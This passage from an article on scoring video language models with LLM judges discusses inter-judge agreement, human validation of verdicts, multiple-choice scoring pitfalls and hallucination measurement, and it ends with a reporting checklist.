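| GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.714 |
| All three (Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two judges) | 0.742 |

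A kappa of 0.778 means that the two judges achieved 77.8% of the agreement possible beyond chance, not that they agreed on 77.8% of the claims. This is fairly high, but some set-ups gave answers so poor that almost every claim was missing, which made them easy to label. Agreement on difficult answers could be lower. The paper also doesn't report whether the three judges ranked the 33 set-ups in the same order.

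High agreement doesn't show that the judges are right. When two judges give different labels to a claim, at least one of them must be wrong, so

$$e_1 + e_2 \ge 1 - p_o,$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are their error rates. Disagreement on 10% of claims means that the judges are wrong at least 5% of the time on average. Agreement puts no upper limit on their errors. Two judges that both accepted every stock refusal, as GPT-3.5 often did, could have a kappa of 1 while marking all those answers wrongly.

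Judges with similar training are more likely to share such mistakes, and two of the three judges in *LF-VideoQA* come from the same OpenAI series. Annotators in the paper's human study checked the questions, reference answers and claims, but not the judges' verdicts, so they would not have caught these mistakes.

### Checking verdicts against people

In *Rethinking RAG in Long Videos* (2026), two annotators checked 300 right-or-wrong decisions by Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight judge. They agreed with the judge 95.8% of the time (kappa 0.91) and with each other 93.7% of the time (kappa 0.87). However, they could see the judge's decision before making their own, which may have biased them towards it. Having them mark the answers before seeing the judge's decisions would give stronger evidence.

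*S-EMBER* (2026), a test of memory for first-person video, instead gave its judge answers already known to be right or wrong. Gemini 3.1 Flash marked 96.2% of 600 such items correctly. The check is objective, but people had already confirmed that the wrong answers were wrong, so the set probably contains fewer borderline cases than a video model's output.

Human marking is the most expensive of these remedies, but a modest sample is enough to detect a bad judge. If a judge is wrong 5% of the time, a random sample of 300 verdicts estimates that rate with a standard error of about 1.3 points. The sample should cover each video model separately, because a judge that is accurate overall can still be unfair to one model, as MiniCPM's case suggests.

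### Tests that need no judge

Multiple-choice tests don't need a judge. The video model picks a letter and a script compares it with the answer key, so anyone can repeat the scoring exactly. But the score still depends on the script. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, one run scored 17.3% with the official QBench-Video scorer and 50.8% with a more flexible one. The official scorer had rejected 562 of 868 replies because the model put its letter in brackets. Unlike a change of judge, this kind of error is easy to find and fix.

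The answer key can be wrong too. When the paper's authors checked LVBench, a test on long videos, they corrected 20.5% of its keys.

A bigger problem is that part of a high score can come from ruling out unlikely answer options. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 80.6% on EgoSchema with the video and 47.6% without it, while guessing would give 20%. Across six tests, it kept about half of its accuracy without the video.

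Multiple choice also leaves hallucination largely unmeasured, because a model that only picks a letter has no chance to invent anything. *Do Video-LLMs Actually Watch?* (2026) asked the same questions about characters' outfits with and without answer options. LLaVA-NeXT-Video's score fell from 23.3% with options to 2.9% when it had to describe the outfits in order, and InternVL2's fell from 38.0% to 13.0%. Of LLaVA-NeXT-Video's failures, 81% involved outfits that weren't in the reference. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only about 50 questions and a Claude judge marked the descriptions. Still, a test of whether preference training reduces hallucination needs to use open-ended answers.

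A useful compromise is to show an agent only the question while it searches the video, then reveal the options when it has to choose. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, accuracy under this method stayed within 3.4 points of the ordinary multiple-choice score in all 18 comparisons. The agent can't use the options to guide its search, and no judge has to interpret a written answer. The agent can still guess from the options at the last step, so the method doesn't replace a test of free answers.

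For most papers, the best option is to report a multiple-choice test alongside a GPT-scored one. If a new training method improves results on both, a change of judge is unlikely to fully explain the gain. If it improves results only on the GPT-scored test, the method may have made the model's open-ended answers better or just more appealing to the judge.

### A checklist for authors and readers

Authors should:

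- name the judge's exact version, the scoring date, the prompt and the settings, including the software and hardware for a judge they run themselves;
- mark every model in a comparison with the same judge, and put copied scores in a separate table;
- publish the video model's answers and the judge's raw replies;
- have a judge from another company mark at least a sample, and report both sets of scores;
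- have people mark a random sample from each model without seeing the judge's verdicts;
- add a multiple-choice test, with a score for the same model without the video.

Readers should:

- check whether the same judge marked both models before comparing their scores;
- treat an undated "GPT-3.5" score as having an unknown judge;
- distrust small leads that rest on a converted score or on one judge;
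- look for evidence that the judge agrees with people, since agreement with another judge isn't enough.
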